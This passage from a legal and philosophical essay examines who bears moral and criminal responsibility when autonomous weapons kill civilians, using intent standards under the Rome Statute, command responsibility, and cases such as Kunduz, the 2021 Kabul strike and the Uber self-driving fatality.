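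However, control over a risk does not always lead to blame. In another of Himmelreich's examples, the leader of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, and both the climber and a ranger die. The leader must explain the decision and perhaps apologize, but deserves blame only if the decision was careless or reckless. A commander who took a reasonable risk with an autonomous weapon is in the same position. Himmelreich therefore shows that a commander can be responsible in the sense of having to answer for the decision, but there may still be wrongful deaths for which nobody is to blame.

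### When sending the weapon is negligent

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make choices that their commanders do not fully control but are too young to bear full moral responsibility for them. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) uses the same comparison against him. The Lord's Resistance Army, an armed group in central Africa, abducted children and made them fight. Simpson and Müller think the group's leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him are clearly responsible for the killings those children carried out. They argue that it is negligent to give weapons to someone who lacks the technical and moral competence to use them, so senior officers and politicians would usually be responsible for wrongful killings by a weapon that was almost, but not quite, a moral agent.

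Simpson and Müller accept that a responsibility gap can exist in cases that don't involve autonomous weapons. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys murdered a toddler in Britain. If the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen the murder, nobody was fully responsible for the death. Killings by Joseph Kony's child soldiers are different because he intended the children to kill.

An autonomous weapon could resemble either case, depending on what people knew about it. If it attacked surrendering soldiers in trials, the officer who sends it into battle anyway is negligent. If it passed 30,000 realistic trials and then attacked some, the officer is more like the parents. Negligence therefore explains who is to blame for a badly tested weapon, but not for a well-tested one that fails in a way nobody had reason to expect. (The next section covers how criminal courts treat intent and recklessness.)

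### Failures that nobody had a duty to prevent

Simpson and Müller accept that autonomous weapons would cause some deaths for which nobody is to blame, but deny that this makes the weapons wrong to use. Their first example is a bridge, for which public officials decide how much weight, wind and water it must withstand, engineers build it to that standard, and drivers must obey the weight limit. If a seven-ton lorry brings down a bridge with a five-ton limit, the driver is to blame. If the bridge falls because the concrete contained too much sand, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if it falls in a once-in-300-years flood, there may be nobody to blame, because making it strong enough would have taken money that could do more good elsewhere.

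They call the required level of reliability a tolerance level. For some products, a single failure does not show whether the product meets it. Suppose regulators accept that a malaria drug will cause hallucinations in one patient in 1,000. If one patient hallucinates, the drug may be within that rate or above it, and regulators would need records from many patients to find out which. The company may owe compensation even if it did nothing wrong.

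An autonomous weapon would have to meet a similar standard for sparing civilians. Regulators would be to blame if they failed to set one, engineers if they failed to meet it, and commanders if they used the weapon outside its approved conditions. If everyone did their part, the remaining wrongful deaths would be tragic but nobody's fault.

It is hard to explain why civilians should have to accept any such deaths, since they never agreed to the risk. Simpson and Müller respond with a comparison adapted from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face some risk of death.

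| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
| Reduce everyone's risk equally | 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| Protect most people at the expense of a few | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| Protect everyone, but some more than others | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

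The third policy saves more lives than the second, but seems unfair because a million people face five times their original risk. The fourth leaves everyone safer, but would still be unfair if reducing everyone's risk to 1 in 2 million could save the same number of lives. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could resemble the fourth policy, with no risk to the soldiers they replace and less risk to civilians on the other side than human soldiers pose. The risk could not be distributed equally, because the soldiers would no longer be on the battlefield.

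This justification has two demanding conditions. The weapon must expose civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. The comparison has to cover the whole military operation, so a weapon that halved the risk of each strike would fail if the army then carried out three times as many strikes. Armed forces would also need good figures on wrongful strikes by human soldiers, and such figures are scarce.

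Besides the risk, Sparrow objects that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin. He thinks their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He allows for accidents, but not for a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible. Simpson and Müller reply that ideas of respect depend partly on convention, and that people who are used to artillery no longer find it especially disrespectful. Familiarity may change how an attack feels, but it does not give relatives an explanation. A public inquiry could give them one, even if it found nobody to blame. That would meet an important part of Sparrow's demand, but not the part that requires someone to be responsible.

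### Accepting responsibility in advance

Few people expect to fill the gap by blaming the machine. Sparrow argues that punishment has to make the offender suffer, and that a machine able to suffer in the right way would be a moral person, so sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* defends punishing robots, but the relatives of the dead would probably find little justice in that. Dismantling a weapon or correcting its software can prevent another attack, but it doesn't punish anyone for the first one.

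In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) propose that before a state deploys an autonomous weapon, a president or senior general should publicly accept responsibility for everything it does, good or bad, an arrangement they call a "blank check". The official would be responsible for a strike even without having contributed to it in any other way. They argue that if nobody is willing to accept this responsibility, the state should not use the weapon.

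Blaming an innocent person after the event would be scapegoating. Champagne and Tonkens think blame is fair if the person gave free and informed consent beforehand, as someone does by taking command of a ship knowing that the captain answers for the crew. They also expect that officials who could be punished will check that the weapon behaves well before they sign to accept responsibility.

Consent can create duties, but it probably cannot create blame. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to repay it if the friend cannot, despite never having spent the money. Similarly, an official who accepts responsibility for a weapon could have a duty to explain its attacks, apologize, resign or even submit to a penalty. But blame is a judgement about what someone did wrong, so an innocent volunteer who served a murderer's prison sentence would not become guilty of the murder.

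Suppose two presidents each sign a formal promise to answer for what an autonomous weapon does, one after ignoring poor test results and the other after careful, independent testing. Both weapons then kill civilians. The first president would deserve blame for the reckless decision even without the promise. Champagne and Tonkens would punish the second president too, which seems unfair despite the promise, because that president did nothing wrong.

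Their proposal is more convincing as a way to create accountability. It gives investigators and relatives a named person to question, and prevents everyone involved from blaming somebody else. But it could also encourage concealment, because the official would face punishment for every wrongful strike. In the United States, senior officials already have to approve some autonomous weapons, but they do so by confirming that the weapon meets the department's requirements. The proposal would also have them promise to answer for its later attacks.

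### Do human soldiers leave the same gap?

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller objects that the argument applies a stricter standard to machines than to soldiers. He made this case in a 2023 article, *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, which Bo summarizes and answers in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*. Heller points out that a normally reliable missile can malfunction and kill civilians, or a soldier can honestly mistake a vehicle for an enemy tank and fire at it. Criminal law generally punishes no one in either case. Heller thinks gaps created by autonomous weapons matter only if they are "larger than the ones that currently exist when states use only human soldiers". He expects them to be smaller, because machines do not panic or seek revenge and should identify targets more accurately.

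The size of the gap can be measured by the number of wrongful strikes for which nobody is to blame, or by their share of all wrongful strikes. Suppose soldiers carry out 1,000 strikes, of which 20 are wrongful, and somebody is to blame for 10 of those. Autonomous weapons carry out another 1,000 strikes, of which 8 are wrongful, and nobody is to blame for any of them. The number of wrongful strikes with nobody to blame has fallen from 10 to 8, but their share has risen from half to 100%. Heller's argument depends on the number, while Sparrow's depends on the share because he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. If the figures were right, the civilians at risk would have good reason to prefer Heller's measure.

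Bo doubts that anyone could produce such figures. There are few statistics on human targeting errors, states have not agreed on an acceptable error rate for machines, and a test result may not hold in a different place. Armed forces also rarely choose between a person and a machine working alone. People choose and label the training data, software suggests targets, and other people act on the suggestions. One person's false assumption can cause a machine error that an analyst then approves.

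These are good reasons to distrust a simple comparison between human and machine accuracy, but they do not rule out every comparison. An army could count all wrongful strikes, whatever mix of human and machine error caused them, and compare units that use an autonomous weapon with similar units that do not. This would require far better records of civilian harm than most armed forces publish.

Bo also objects that Heller treats the existing gap as a fact of war. She agrees that courts seldom punish targeting mistakes, but blames this partly on political choices and on laws written mainly for intentional harm. Calling a death a mistake can also hide a series of avoidable failures. An analyst might say that the commander wanted a low casualty estimate, while the commander says that the intelligence was poor, so everyone can feel blameless. Bo wants the law to pay more attention to people who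 take foreseeable risks or fail to supervise a weapon properly.

The Patriot shootdown of the British Tornado supports Bo on this point. It would be harsh to blame the crew, but other people had set the software's overly broad criteria and designed the crew's training. An investigation that looked only at the crew would find a responsibility gap, but one that examined those earlier decisions might find negligence. Bo also warns against the opposite error. As computers took over more of the flying, people continued to blame pilots for accidents, including some that the pilots had little power to prevent.

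*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) goes further and attributes any accountability gap to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, not to the technology. This is plausible for accountability, since a state can always choose to hold an inquiry and compensate the victims, but less plausible for blame. Even with the legal changes Bo favours, a soldier could make a reasonable mistake, or a weapon could fail in a way that careful testing had not revealed. Heller is probably right that some of these cases will remain, though Bo is right that nobody should assume a death is one of them before investigating it.

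### What each view means for oversight

These views lead to different combinations of supervision before use and liability afterwards.

| View | Before use | After wrongful harm |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | Do not deploy highly autonomous weapons; human approval of each strike helps only for a time | Punishing the commander would be unfair |
| Himmelreich | Commanders must judge the risk before they give the order | Commanders answer for the risk and deserve blame if it was unreasonable |
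| Simpson and Müller | Governments set a safety standard, test weapons against it and license them | Blame falls on whoever failed to meet the standard; some deaths are nobody's fault |
| Champagne and Tonkens | A senior official publicly accepts responsibility | That official faces punishment |
| Heller | Choose weapons that make fewer wrongful attacks than soldiers | Accept that some mistakes lead to no criminal liability, as with human soldiers |
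| Bo | Examine how people and software share decisions | Extend liability to unreasonable risks and failures of supervision |

Other philosophers would decide which weapons to prohibit by how humans supervise them. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, would prohibit weapons that operate without human supervision but allow, under strict conditions, some that a person monitors and can stop.

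Unless Sparrow is right, a state has little reason to choose between supervision and liability, because fair liability depends on decisions made before the attack. Investigators cannot easily show that a commander took an unreasonable risk if nobody measured the risk, or that an engineer fell short of a standard if nobody set one.

They also need records of the weapon's other attacks. Suppose a government permits no more than one wrongful strike in 100, and a weapon makes one in its first 20. A weapon that exactly met the standard would have an 18% chance of making at least one by then, so this is weak evidence that the weapon is worse than permitted. Five wrongful strikes in the first 100 would be much stronger evidence, because a weapon that exactly met the standard would make five or more only about 0.3% of the time. An investigator who saw the file on only one of those strikes might reasonably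 conclude that it was an accident.

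## Criminal liability of the operator

When an autonomous weapon kills civilians, the operator is often the easiest person for investigators to find, because somebody activated the weapon or was watching it during the mission. An army could make the search easier by naming one operator for each weapon before the mission begins. But convicting the operator would depend mainly on what they knew and intended, and the standard for war crimes is high.

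### What a named operator might owe

"Legally responsible" could mean anything from having to explain an attack to going to prison for an accident nobody could have prevented. Existing law treats these possibilities very differently.

| Form of responsibility | What someone must prove | Does existing law allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to answer questions | That the person operated the weapon | Yes, although a criminal suspect can usually stay silent |
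| Military discipline | That the operator broke an order or neglected a duty | Yes, under national military law |
| Criminal liability for fault | A criminal act and a guilty state of mind | Yes, but carelessness is not enough for most war crimes |
| Criminal liability without fault | That the operator's weapon caused the harm | Not for war crimes under the main treaties |

An army can use the first three together, but they may conflict. Operators who fear prosecution have good reason to say nothing, so investigators may never learn what the screen showed. The US armed forces deal with this after aircraft accidents by running a separate safety investigation, in which they can promise witnesses that their statements will not lead to punishment.

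Liability without fault would be the easiest to enforce, but it would punish an operator for a hidden software defect in the same way as for a reckless decision. Some countries already have no-fault offences in other areas of law (SIPRI, 2022).

No state is publicly known to require a named operator for each autonomous weapon. The US directive expects the people who authorize, direct or operate these weapons to take appropriate care, and Britain requires military organizations to appoint senior officers for responsible AI. Neither rule requires a named individual for each weapon. The chair of the CCW expert group proposed in April 2026 that states operate autonomous weapons under "a responsible chain of command and control", according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*. Champagne and Tonkens would name an individual, but it would be a president or senior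 general rather than the operator.

Each of the many people in a chain of command can blame someone else. Naming an operator would prevent this only if the army also recorded every handover, because a munition that circles for nine hours may strike after the person who activated it has gone off duty.

### The war crime of attacking civilians

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for war crimes under its founding treaty, the *Rome Statute*. It normally has jurisdiction only if the crime took place on the territory of a member state or the suspect is a national of one. It must also leave a case to national authorities if they are genuinely dealing with it, and reject cases that are not grave enough. An operator responsible for a single unlawful strike would therefore be more likely to be tried at home than by the ICC.

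Article 8 of the Rome Statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians who are not taking a direct part in hostilities. The ICC's *Elements of Crimes* divides the offence in international conflicts into five elements. Suppose an operator activates a loitering munition to destroy tanks, and it hits a civilian bus.

The prosecution must prove that the accused directed an attack. If an attack begins at activation, as the ICRC maintains, the operator who switched on the munition has probably directed one. The legal scholar Paola Gaeta, whom Bo cites, doubts that a strike caused by a malfunction counts as the user's own act. It is harder to show that an operator who took over later and only watched the screen directed an attack, because that person may not have done anything.

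*The object of the attack was civilians.* In its 2014 judgment against Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, an ICC trial chamber held that civilians must be the "primary object of the attack". Extracts published by the Case Matrix Network show that the chamber excluded attacks on a military objective that incidentally affect civilians, so civilian deaths alone do not prove this element. The operator in the example will say that the attack was directed at tanks.

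*The accused intended civilians to be the object of the attack.* Most cases against operators would fail on this element. Under the Katanga judgment, the accused must also have known that the people under attack were civilians.

*The attack was part of an armed conflict, and the accused knew the facts that made it one.* These last two elements should be easy to prove against a soldier operating a weapon in a war. The operator does not need to have made a legal assessment of the conflict.

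The crime does not require a death, so an operator who deliberately sends a munition at a civilian bus is guilty even if it misses.

A different crime applies if the munition hits the right tank but the explosion kills people in a nearby market. Article 8 forbids launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the expected military advantage. An operator may therefore be certain that civilians will die and still act lawfully, if the harm is not excessive. The Statute includes this crime only for international conflicts, not for civil wars.

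Neither crime fits the most likely violation well. In *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Bo (2022) expects autonomous weapons to lead more often to indiscriminate attacks, which strike soldiers and civilians without distinction, than to deliberate attacks on civilians. The Rome Statute has no separate crime for indiscriminate attacks. International courts have filled the gap by treating some of them as attacks on civilians. But the two involve different states of mind, since someone who targets civilians wants to hit them, while someone who attacks indiscriminately does not care enough about whom the weapon hits.

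Judges can infer intent from the choice of weapon. In the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered the use of "baby-bombs", home-made mortars that were difficult to aim. The judges inferred from these weapons that the attackers had wanted to affect Muslim civilians, according to extracts from the Case Matrix Network. A prosecutor could make a similar argument against an operator who sent a munition into a crowded town knowing that it could not distinguish a bus from a tank. The argument would be much weaker if the munition could usually distinguish them.

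### From intent to negligence

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires "intent and knowledge" unless another rule provides otherwise. People intend their conduct if they mean to engage in it. They intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The awareness test covers someone who does not want civilians to die but is practically certain that they will.

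Lawyers distinguish several weaker states of mind. A person acts with *dolus eventualis*, a concept from civil law systems such as Germany's, when they foresee a harmful result and accept or reconcile themselves to it. Recklessness, its closest equivalent in common law systems such as England's, means knowingly taking an unjustifiable risk. Negligence means failing to take the care a reasonable person would, perhaps without noticing the risk.

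Additional Protocol I uses a broader standard than the Rome Statute. It requires states to punish people who "wilfully" make civilians the object of attack or launch certain other unlawful attacks, if the attack causes death or serious injury. The ICRC's commentary, which SIPRI quotes, interprets "wilfully" to include recklessness but not "ordinary negligence or lack of foresight". The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took the same view, though some lawyers still dispute it.

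The difference matters most for an operator who knows about a risk but does not want the harm. The table shows how each standard applies to an operator who wants to destroy a tank and knows how likely the weapon is to hit a civilian bus instead.

| State of mind | 1% chance | 20% chance | 95% chance | Enough for the war crime? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | No | No | No, unless a court infers that the bus was the real target | Yes, under both treaties |
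| Near-certain knowledge | No | No | Arguable | Yes, on the usual reading of both |
| *Dolus eventualis* | Unlikely | Yes, if the operator accepted that result | Very likely | Protocol I: yes; Rome Statute: disputed |
| Recklessness | Only if the risk was unjustifiable | Probably | Almost certainly | Protocol I: yes, on the ICRC's reading; Rome Statute: generally no |
| Negligence | Only if a careful operator would have refused | Probably | Almost certainly | No, under either treaty |

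Even if the weapon had a 95% chance of hitting the bus, a strict judge might not call that practical certainty, because one time in 20 it would not hit the bus. The Katanga judgment also makes conviction harder. The chamber treated making civilians the object of attack as conduct, which the accused must mean to engage in, rather than as a consequence that the accused merely expects. SIPRI and Bo nevertheless regard near-certain knowledge as sufficient. In practice, the operator's main problem would be credibility, because judges can infer intent from the means of attack and may not believe that anyone would use such a weapon to attack tanks.

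An operator who accepts a 20% chance of destroying a bus, without a very strong reason, has probably acted recklessly and could be guilty under the "wilfully" standard, but would probably be acquitted under the Rome Statute. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the Katanga judgment confirms that the Statute excludes both recklessness and *dolus eventualis*, although SIPRI describes the exclusion of *dolus eventualis* as still open to debate.

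Whether taking a 1% risk is reasonable or reckless depends on the circumstances. It might be reasonable if the weapon is about to destroy a rocket launcher that is firing on a town. It would be much harder to defend if the target is an empty supply lorry and the operator could have waited ten minutes for the bus to leave.

An operator who runs 300 independent missions, each with a 1% chance of hitting civilians, has a 95% chance of hitting civilians at least once. The operator can therefore be almost certain that the campaign will hit civilians, but not that any particular mission will. Courts normally examine particular attacks, so near-certainty about the whole campaign may not count as intent.

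A reported case from Gaza shows that the problem arises in practice. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) cites reports that AI-generated targets there had an error rate of 10%. People approved those strikes, so the weapons were not autonomous. But if the figure is right and the errors were independent, anyone who approved 30 targets had a 96% chance of approving at least one wrong target.

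### What the operator actually knew

The percentages in the table are for an operator who knows the risk. A real operator might know only that the weapon passed its tests and that reviewers approved it. SIPRI points out that users are entitled to assume that a weapon's developers and testers did their jobs properly. This is reasonable, since no operator can repeat 30,000 trials before a mission.

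Bo argues in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021) that standards based on risk-taking would deal better with people who knowingly endanger civilians. But according to a summary by the Asser Institute, a research centre in The Hague, even *dolus eventualis* might not be enough to convict the operator in most situations where people and machines work together. *Dolus eventualis* and recklessness both require awareness of the risk, and automation can prevent that awareness. An operator who sees a vehicle labelled "tank" with high confidence may never consider that it could be a bus.

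Changing the Rome Statute to include recklessness would therefore help prosecute the operator who knew about the 20% risk and went ahead, but not the one who trusted the display. Better records could help prosecute both. If the weapon's manual prohibits use near civilian traffic and the operator signed to confirm having read it, a prosecutor has evidence of what the operator knew. SIPRI reports a similar argument that using a weapon outside the conditions approved by its legal reviewers could help to prove intent or knowledge.

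### Failing to press the stop button

An operator who only monitors the weapon can do wrong by failing to act. For example, an operator whose screen clearly shows a bus might have 10 seconds to stop the attack and do nothing. Most national legal systems can treat this failure as equivalent to an act if the operator had a duty to prevent the harm. Additional Protocol I also requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to act.

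Liability for omissions is less certain under the Rome Statute. Its drafters considered a general rule on omissions but left it out, and scholars disagree about what follows from that. Bo identifies another obstacle in the Statute's crime of attacking civilians, which is defined by conduct, whereas liability for omissions usually applies to crimes defined by a result, such as a death. The duty to take precautions does not solve the problem, because neither treaty makes failing to take them a war crime in itself.

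Where failing to act can be a crime, the prosecution must normally show that the accused was able to act. This protects an operator who had three seconds to assess each of several diving drones, or whose radio link had failed. It also makes the weapon's design important evidence at trial. If nobody could have pressed the stop button in time, the operator has a defence, even if the manual clearly makes the operator responsible.

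### Mistakes and orders

An honest mistake about the facts can lead to an acquittal. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility only if it "negates the mental element". An operator who sincerely believed that a bus was a troop carrier did not intend to attack civilians. The article does not require the mistake to be reasonable, although judges are less likely to believe a very unreasonable one. If the charge is based on negligence, however, an unreasonable mistake may itself be what the operator did wrong.

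Not knowing the law is a much weaker defence. An operator cannot escape conviction merely by saying they did not know that attacking civilians is a crime.

Following orders gives an operator limited protection. Article 33 excuses a subordinate who had a legal duty to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, but only if the order was not manifestly unlawful. An order to send a munition at a bus full of refugees would be manifestly unlawful. An order to activate an approved weapon in an approved area usually would not be, even if the weapon then struck the wrong target.

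### Military discipline

Military law can punish carelessness that falls well short of a war crime. Under US law, service members commit dereliction of duty if they wilfully or negligently fail to perform duties they knew or should have known about. The 2019 Manual for Courts-Martial set maximum sentences from three months' confinement for simple neglect to two years for wilful dereliction that causes death or serious injury. More serious carelessness that kills someone can amount to involuntary manslaughter.

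For the operator of an autonomous weapon, dereliction might mean ignoring the manual, skipping a required check of civilian traffic or looking away from the screen. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the operator meant to harm civilians, but they would have to show what a careful operator would have done. SIPRI warns that automation bias and confusing displays can make this difficult, because they may hide the risk even from an operator trying to do the job properly.

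Even when prosecutors begin with serious charges, the punishment can be small. In April 2002 Major Harry Schmidt, a US F-16 pilot, bombed Canadian soldiers training near Kandahar, killing four. Schmidt believed they were shooting at the aircraft, but a controller had told him to hold fire. The Air Force charged him with involuntary manslaughter and dereliction of duty. In 2004 it dropped the criminal case, and a general found him guilty of dereliction at a disciplinary hearing, reprimanded him and took about $5,700 of his pay.

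Commanders can also act without a trial, for example by reprimanding an operator, removing them from a post or requiring retraining. These measures are quick and can keep an unsafe operator away from a weapon. An armed force imposes them on its own members, often in private.

### Kunduz and Kabul

Two US attacks in Afghanistan show what has happened when people, not machines, chose the wrong target.

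On 3 October 2015 an AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz for about half an hour, killing at least 42 people. The crew were looking for another building, which the Taliban had seized. US Central Command's investigation, published in April 2016, found that the aircraft had taken off early, without a full briefing, and that its data link had failed, so the crew did not have the list of protected sites. The coordinates they received led their sensors to an open field, and they picked out the hospital because it roughly matched a description of the target. Shortly before firing, they sent its coordinates to their headquarters, where nobody noticed that they belonged to a hospital on the no-strike list.

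Central Command concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. It decided that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had known the building was a hospital. Sixteen people, including a general, received administrative or disciplinary sanctions such as reprimands, removal from command and retraining, but none faced criminal charges. Médecins Sans Frontières objected that the sanctions were out of proportion to the destruction and deaths.

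On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, a US drone strike killed ten civilians, including seven children. Operators had followed a white car for about eight hours, believing its driver was preparing another bombing. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organization. The military initially defended the strike but admitted its mistake more than two weeks later, after journalists had investigated.

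Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike. He found execution errors, poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to interpret new information as support for existing beliefs). The video showed a child in the area about two minutes before the missile launch, although Said thought this was easy to miss in real time. He found no violation of the law of war and left decisions about discipline to commanders. In December 2021, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted their recommendation to punish nobody.

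| | Kunduz, 2015 | Kabul, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | At least 42 | 10 |
| Official finding | Violations of the law of armed conflict, but no war crime | No violation of the law of war |
| People sanctioned | 16 | None |
| Criminal charges | None | None |

These two cases show that a criminal trial does not always follow even when a human fires the weapon, but they come from one country's armed forces and cannot show how often such strikes are punished. In each case, several people contributed to the mistake and none of them intended the result. An autonomous weapon could add a software error to a similar series of mistakes. Bo observed in 2025 that nobody had yet been prosecuted for war crimes over the use of an autonomous weapon or another AI-enabled targeting system.

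### The moral crumple zone

Critics of operator liability also worry about the opposite outcome, in which the operator takes too much of the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a nearby human with little control absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

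One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting down pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, and the operators misjudged it from an indirect reading. Managers had also ignored earlier trouble with the plant's filters.

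Aviation has a rule much like the one a named operator would need. Elish notes that US regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and the final authority over its operation, regardless of how much of the flying is automated. When ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected and the crew suddenly had to fly by hand. They failed to recover, and all 228 people on board died. Under certification standards, an autopilot can count as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, even if people are known to be bad at such sudden handovers.

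Elish does not claim that operators always take the blame. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Its technicians could not see what was going wrong, and the public blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish's argument is also mainly about public perceptions, not court decisions. A criminal trial, with its rules of evidence and requirement of fault, might correct a false impression.

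### The Uber prosecution

The first fatal collision between a self-driving car and a pedestrian is a test case for operator liability. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Within days, Tempe's police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against Vasquez.

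The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found serious faults in the system. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, and had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

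The board nevertheless found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor safety management, including weak supervision of drivers, as a contributing factor. Police said Vasquez had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she was only listening to it and had looked down at a work device.

In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

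The outcome partly fits Elish's argument, because only the person nearest to the machine faced prosecution, although several people and a company contributed to the death. Uber had also given her a job that people do badly, watching a system that almost never needed intervention.

But Vasquez had a brake pedal and a clear road ahead, and an attentive driver might well have prevented the crash. If the board was right about the phone, she deserved some of the blame. Her conviction was less unfair than the lack of any comparable proceeding against those who designed her job. The lighter final charge also suggests that a court case can produce a more measured result than the early headlines.

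War crimes law makes this kind of scapegoating less likely, because carelessness of the sort alleged against Vasquez would not be enough to convict a weapon's operator. The risk of scapegoating is greater in military discipline, where negligence can be enough for punishment and the officers who decide the case may have bought the weapon or written its training programme. The reprimand that an Army board recommended after the second Patriot shootdown may be an example.

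### More care and the power to refuse

Supporters of holding a named operator responsible can reply that this changes the operator's behaviour before anything goes wrong. There is some experimental evidence for this. In 2000 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that people made fewer automation bias errors in a simulated flight task if they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The participants were students who were not in danger, so the effect might be smaller in war. Accountability also cannot help operators who have no independent information to check.

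Naming an operator could be more useful if that person were free to refuse to activate the weapon. An operator who sees refugees on the road, or knows that a software update has not been tested in snow, could then stop the mission before the risk arises. Refusing at that stage is a more realistic form of control than a veto in the last few seconds of an attack.

Existing law does not give operators a general right to refuse orders. They must disobey a manifestly unlawful order, but an order to activate an approved weapon despite a 20% risk may not be manifestly unlawful. An operator given such an order could be charged with disobedience for refusing it or with recklessness for obeying it. An army that wanted its named operators to take responsibility would have to remove this dilemma.

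Before each mission, operators could receive a short statement of the approved conditions and known error rates. They would sign to accept the mission or record why they refused, and a superior who wanted to go ahead anyway would have to sign instead. If the weapon then hit a bus, investigators could see who knew about the risk and who decided to take it. An operator who had accepted a mission within the approved conditions and watched it carefully would have a strong defence, while one who had ignored a warning would find it much harder to claim an honest mistake.

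## Liability of commanders, reviewers and developers

Decisions about an autonomous weapon usually involve more people, over a longer time, than decisions about other weapons. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a SIPRI study (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin 2022), therefore looks beyond the operator. Commanders may be liable for what their subordinates did, and developers for assisting a crime. In both cases, a prosecutor normally has to show that somebody committed a war crime with the weapon, which is often the hardest part.

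### Ordering an attack and failing to prevent one

A commander who orders an operator to send a loitering munition at a bus full of civilians is directly liable for the attack under Article 25 of the Rome Statute. The prosecutor must prove the same intent and knowledge as for an operator. Article 25 also covers people who commit a crime through someone else, whether or not that other person is guilty, so a court could convict a commander who knew the vehicle was a bus but told the operator it was a troop carrier.

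Command responsibility applies to superiors who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Additional Protocol I was the first treaty to include it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute contains the ICC's version, which has a stricter test of knowledge for civilian superiors than for military commanders.

| | Ordering an attack | Command responsibility: military commander | Command responsibility: civilian superior |
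|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Gave the order | Failed to control forces properly and to prevent, repress or report their crimes | The same failure, for crimes within the superior's area of responsibility |
| State of mind | Intent and knowledge | Knew or should have known of the crimes | Knew, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them |
| Must a subordinate be guilty? | No, if the commander used an unsuspecting operator | Yes, on the stricter reading | Yes, on the stricter reading |

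The superior must have had effective control, meaning the practical ability to prevent or repress the crimes or report them to the authorities. In 2016 ICC trial judges listed ten signs of such control in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose troops had committed crimes in the Central African Republic. The signs included the power to give orders and ensure that troops obeyed them, to discipline or remove soldiers, and to control weapons and money.

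The "should have known" standard is close to negligence and far easier to prove than intent. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a narrower test, which required commanders to have information that put them on notice. Bo and colleagues report an argument that commanders must also keep up with the technology, and would be negligent if they knew that a software update could make a weapon more accurate but did not install it. This duty needs a limit, because tests done before an update are weaker evidence of how the weapon will behave after it. A commander might reasonably wait until engineers had tested the update.

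Superiors must take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power, but not every conceivable measure. Appeals judges acquitted Bemba in 2018, partly because the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulty of controlling troops in another country. For autonomous weapons, *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) suggests measures such as training operators to recognize malfunctions, limiting the area and duration of missions, and requiring reports on attacks. These duties guide commanders' supervision even if nobody is ever prosecuted.

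### Why a weapon is not a subordinate

Command responsibility attracts lawyers who want to hold someone liable when the operator lacked intent, because it requires a lower standard of knowledge. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) argues that a commander's control over an autonomous weapon resembles control over soldiers, since the commander can direct, withdraw or replace it. On this view, a commander could be liable for failing to prevent the weapon's "crimes".

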